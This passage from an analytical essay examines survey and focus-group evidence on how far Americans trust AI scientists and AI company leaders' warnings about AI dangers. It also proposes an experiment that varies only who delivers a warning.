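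Working outside a company doesn't guarantee trust either. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025 about different kinds of scientists. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that AI scientists scored 2.97 out of 5 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists and about 3.6 for scientists in general. That score reflects lukewarm trust rather than hostility. Respondents may also have been thinking of company researchers, because many of the best-known AI scientists work for labs.

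AI scientists did worst on unintended consequences, scoring 2.33 in 2025 against 2.99 for climate scientists. A low score here means that people think the research creates unintended dangers. The labs themselves warn of similar dangers, so people can rate AI scientists poorly because they believe the technology is dangerous.

Political ideology explained only 2% to 7% of the differences in how people saw AI scientists, compared with 31% for climate scientists. Dror Walter, who led the study, said AI had not become a partisan subject in the United States, "at least not yet". Polls from 2026 suggest this may be changing. About three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Politico found a smaller gap on the risk to humanity, which 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's considered at least moderate.

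### An experiment that changes only the speaker

None of these studies varied only the speaker. Engagious varied the speaker and the evidence together, the Seismic test varied the danger described, and the Harvard event had a single main speaker. The classic experiments on speakers who argue against their own interest did vary the speaker, but they were about subjects such as crime and pollution.

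Researchers could test whom the public believes with a simple experiment. They would write one paragraph warning that a future AI system might escape human control. Each reader would see it attributed at random to a lab's chief executive, an employee who had just resigned, a university professor or a government testing body. Researchers would then ask readers how likely they thought the danger was and whether they believed the speaker was honest. Half of each group could also read about a real incident, which would show whether evidence matters more when people distrust the speaker.

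If about half of readers accept a warning from one speaker, a study needs roughly 1,600 people per speaker to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in acceptance between two speakers. Comparing four speakers would therefore require more than 6,000 people, which is far more than a focus group can hold but only somewhat more than the largest of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Researchers could readily run a study of that size.

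### Where the fear comes from

Many people probably feared AI for reasons that had little to do with the leaders they distrust. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, a Yahoo and YouGov poll in November 2025, ten months before Coxon resigned, found that most Americans already thought AI would destroy humanity one day. Others have had unpleasant experiences with AI or fear for their jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people often see AI as one part of a system that is making their lives more pressured and less stable. Knowledge may also contribute, since people who knew more about AI's abilities were more worried in the Future of Life Institute's survey.

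Fiction gives people a picture of the danger. The August focus groups mentioned *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, though only after a prompt about Hollywood in the script. Films can't explain the whole pattern, because everyone in the July groups had grown up with the same ones and the conservatives still found the danger implausible. Stories that have been familiar for decades also can't easily explain why liberals became much more worried between 2023 and 2026 while conservatives didn't. Fiction seems more likely to help people imagine a danger they already take seriously for other reasons.

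People may also hear the warnings as admissions. Senator Bernie Sanders did, writing in a post quoted by Common Dreams (2026) that even those who build AI "admit" it could endanger humanity's future. Such a statement can convince someone who already dislikes AI companies because it seems to count against the speaker. This would explain how a person can distrust Altman and Amodei and still believe them on this subject. Some of the roughly half of Americans who told Politico that the leaders were sincere may have reasoned this way.

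But the July focus groups suggest the effect has limits. The script used the executives' warnings almost exactly as Sanders did, as testimony from the people who provide the technology, and it failed with conservatives. They may have seen the warnings as a sales pitch, or doubted that anyone could know such a thing. Engagious reports that before the Hugging Face account, participants could regard the dangers as "fearmongering".

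Distrust can also cause fear of AI. The chance of a disaster depends partly on how careful the people in charge are, so anyone who thinks AI companies are reckless has a reason to expect a worse outcome from the same technology. Coxon's posts encouraged both distrust and fear.

Of these explanations, existing fears probably account for the largest share, because so much of the concern predates September. Admission and distrust help explain why people did not dismiss the danger when they heard about it from an unpopular executive. Pollsters could learn more by asking the same respondents whether the leaders of AI companies are honest about the dangers and whether they would manage them responsibly. A respondent could consistently answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and would then have good reason to want an outsider to set the standards.
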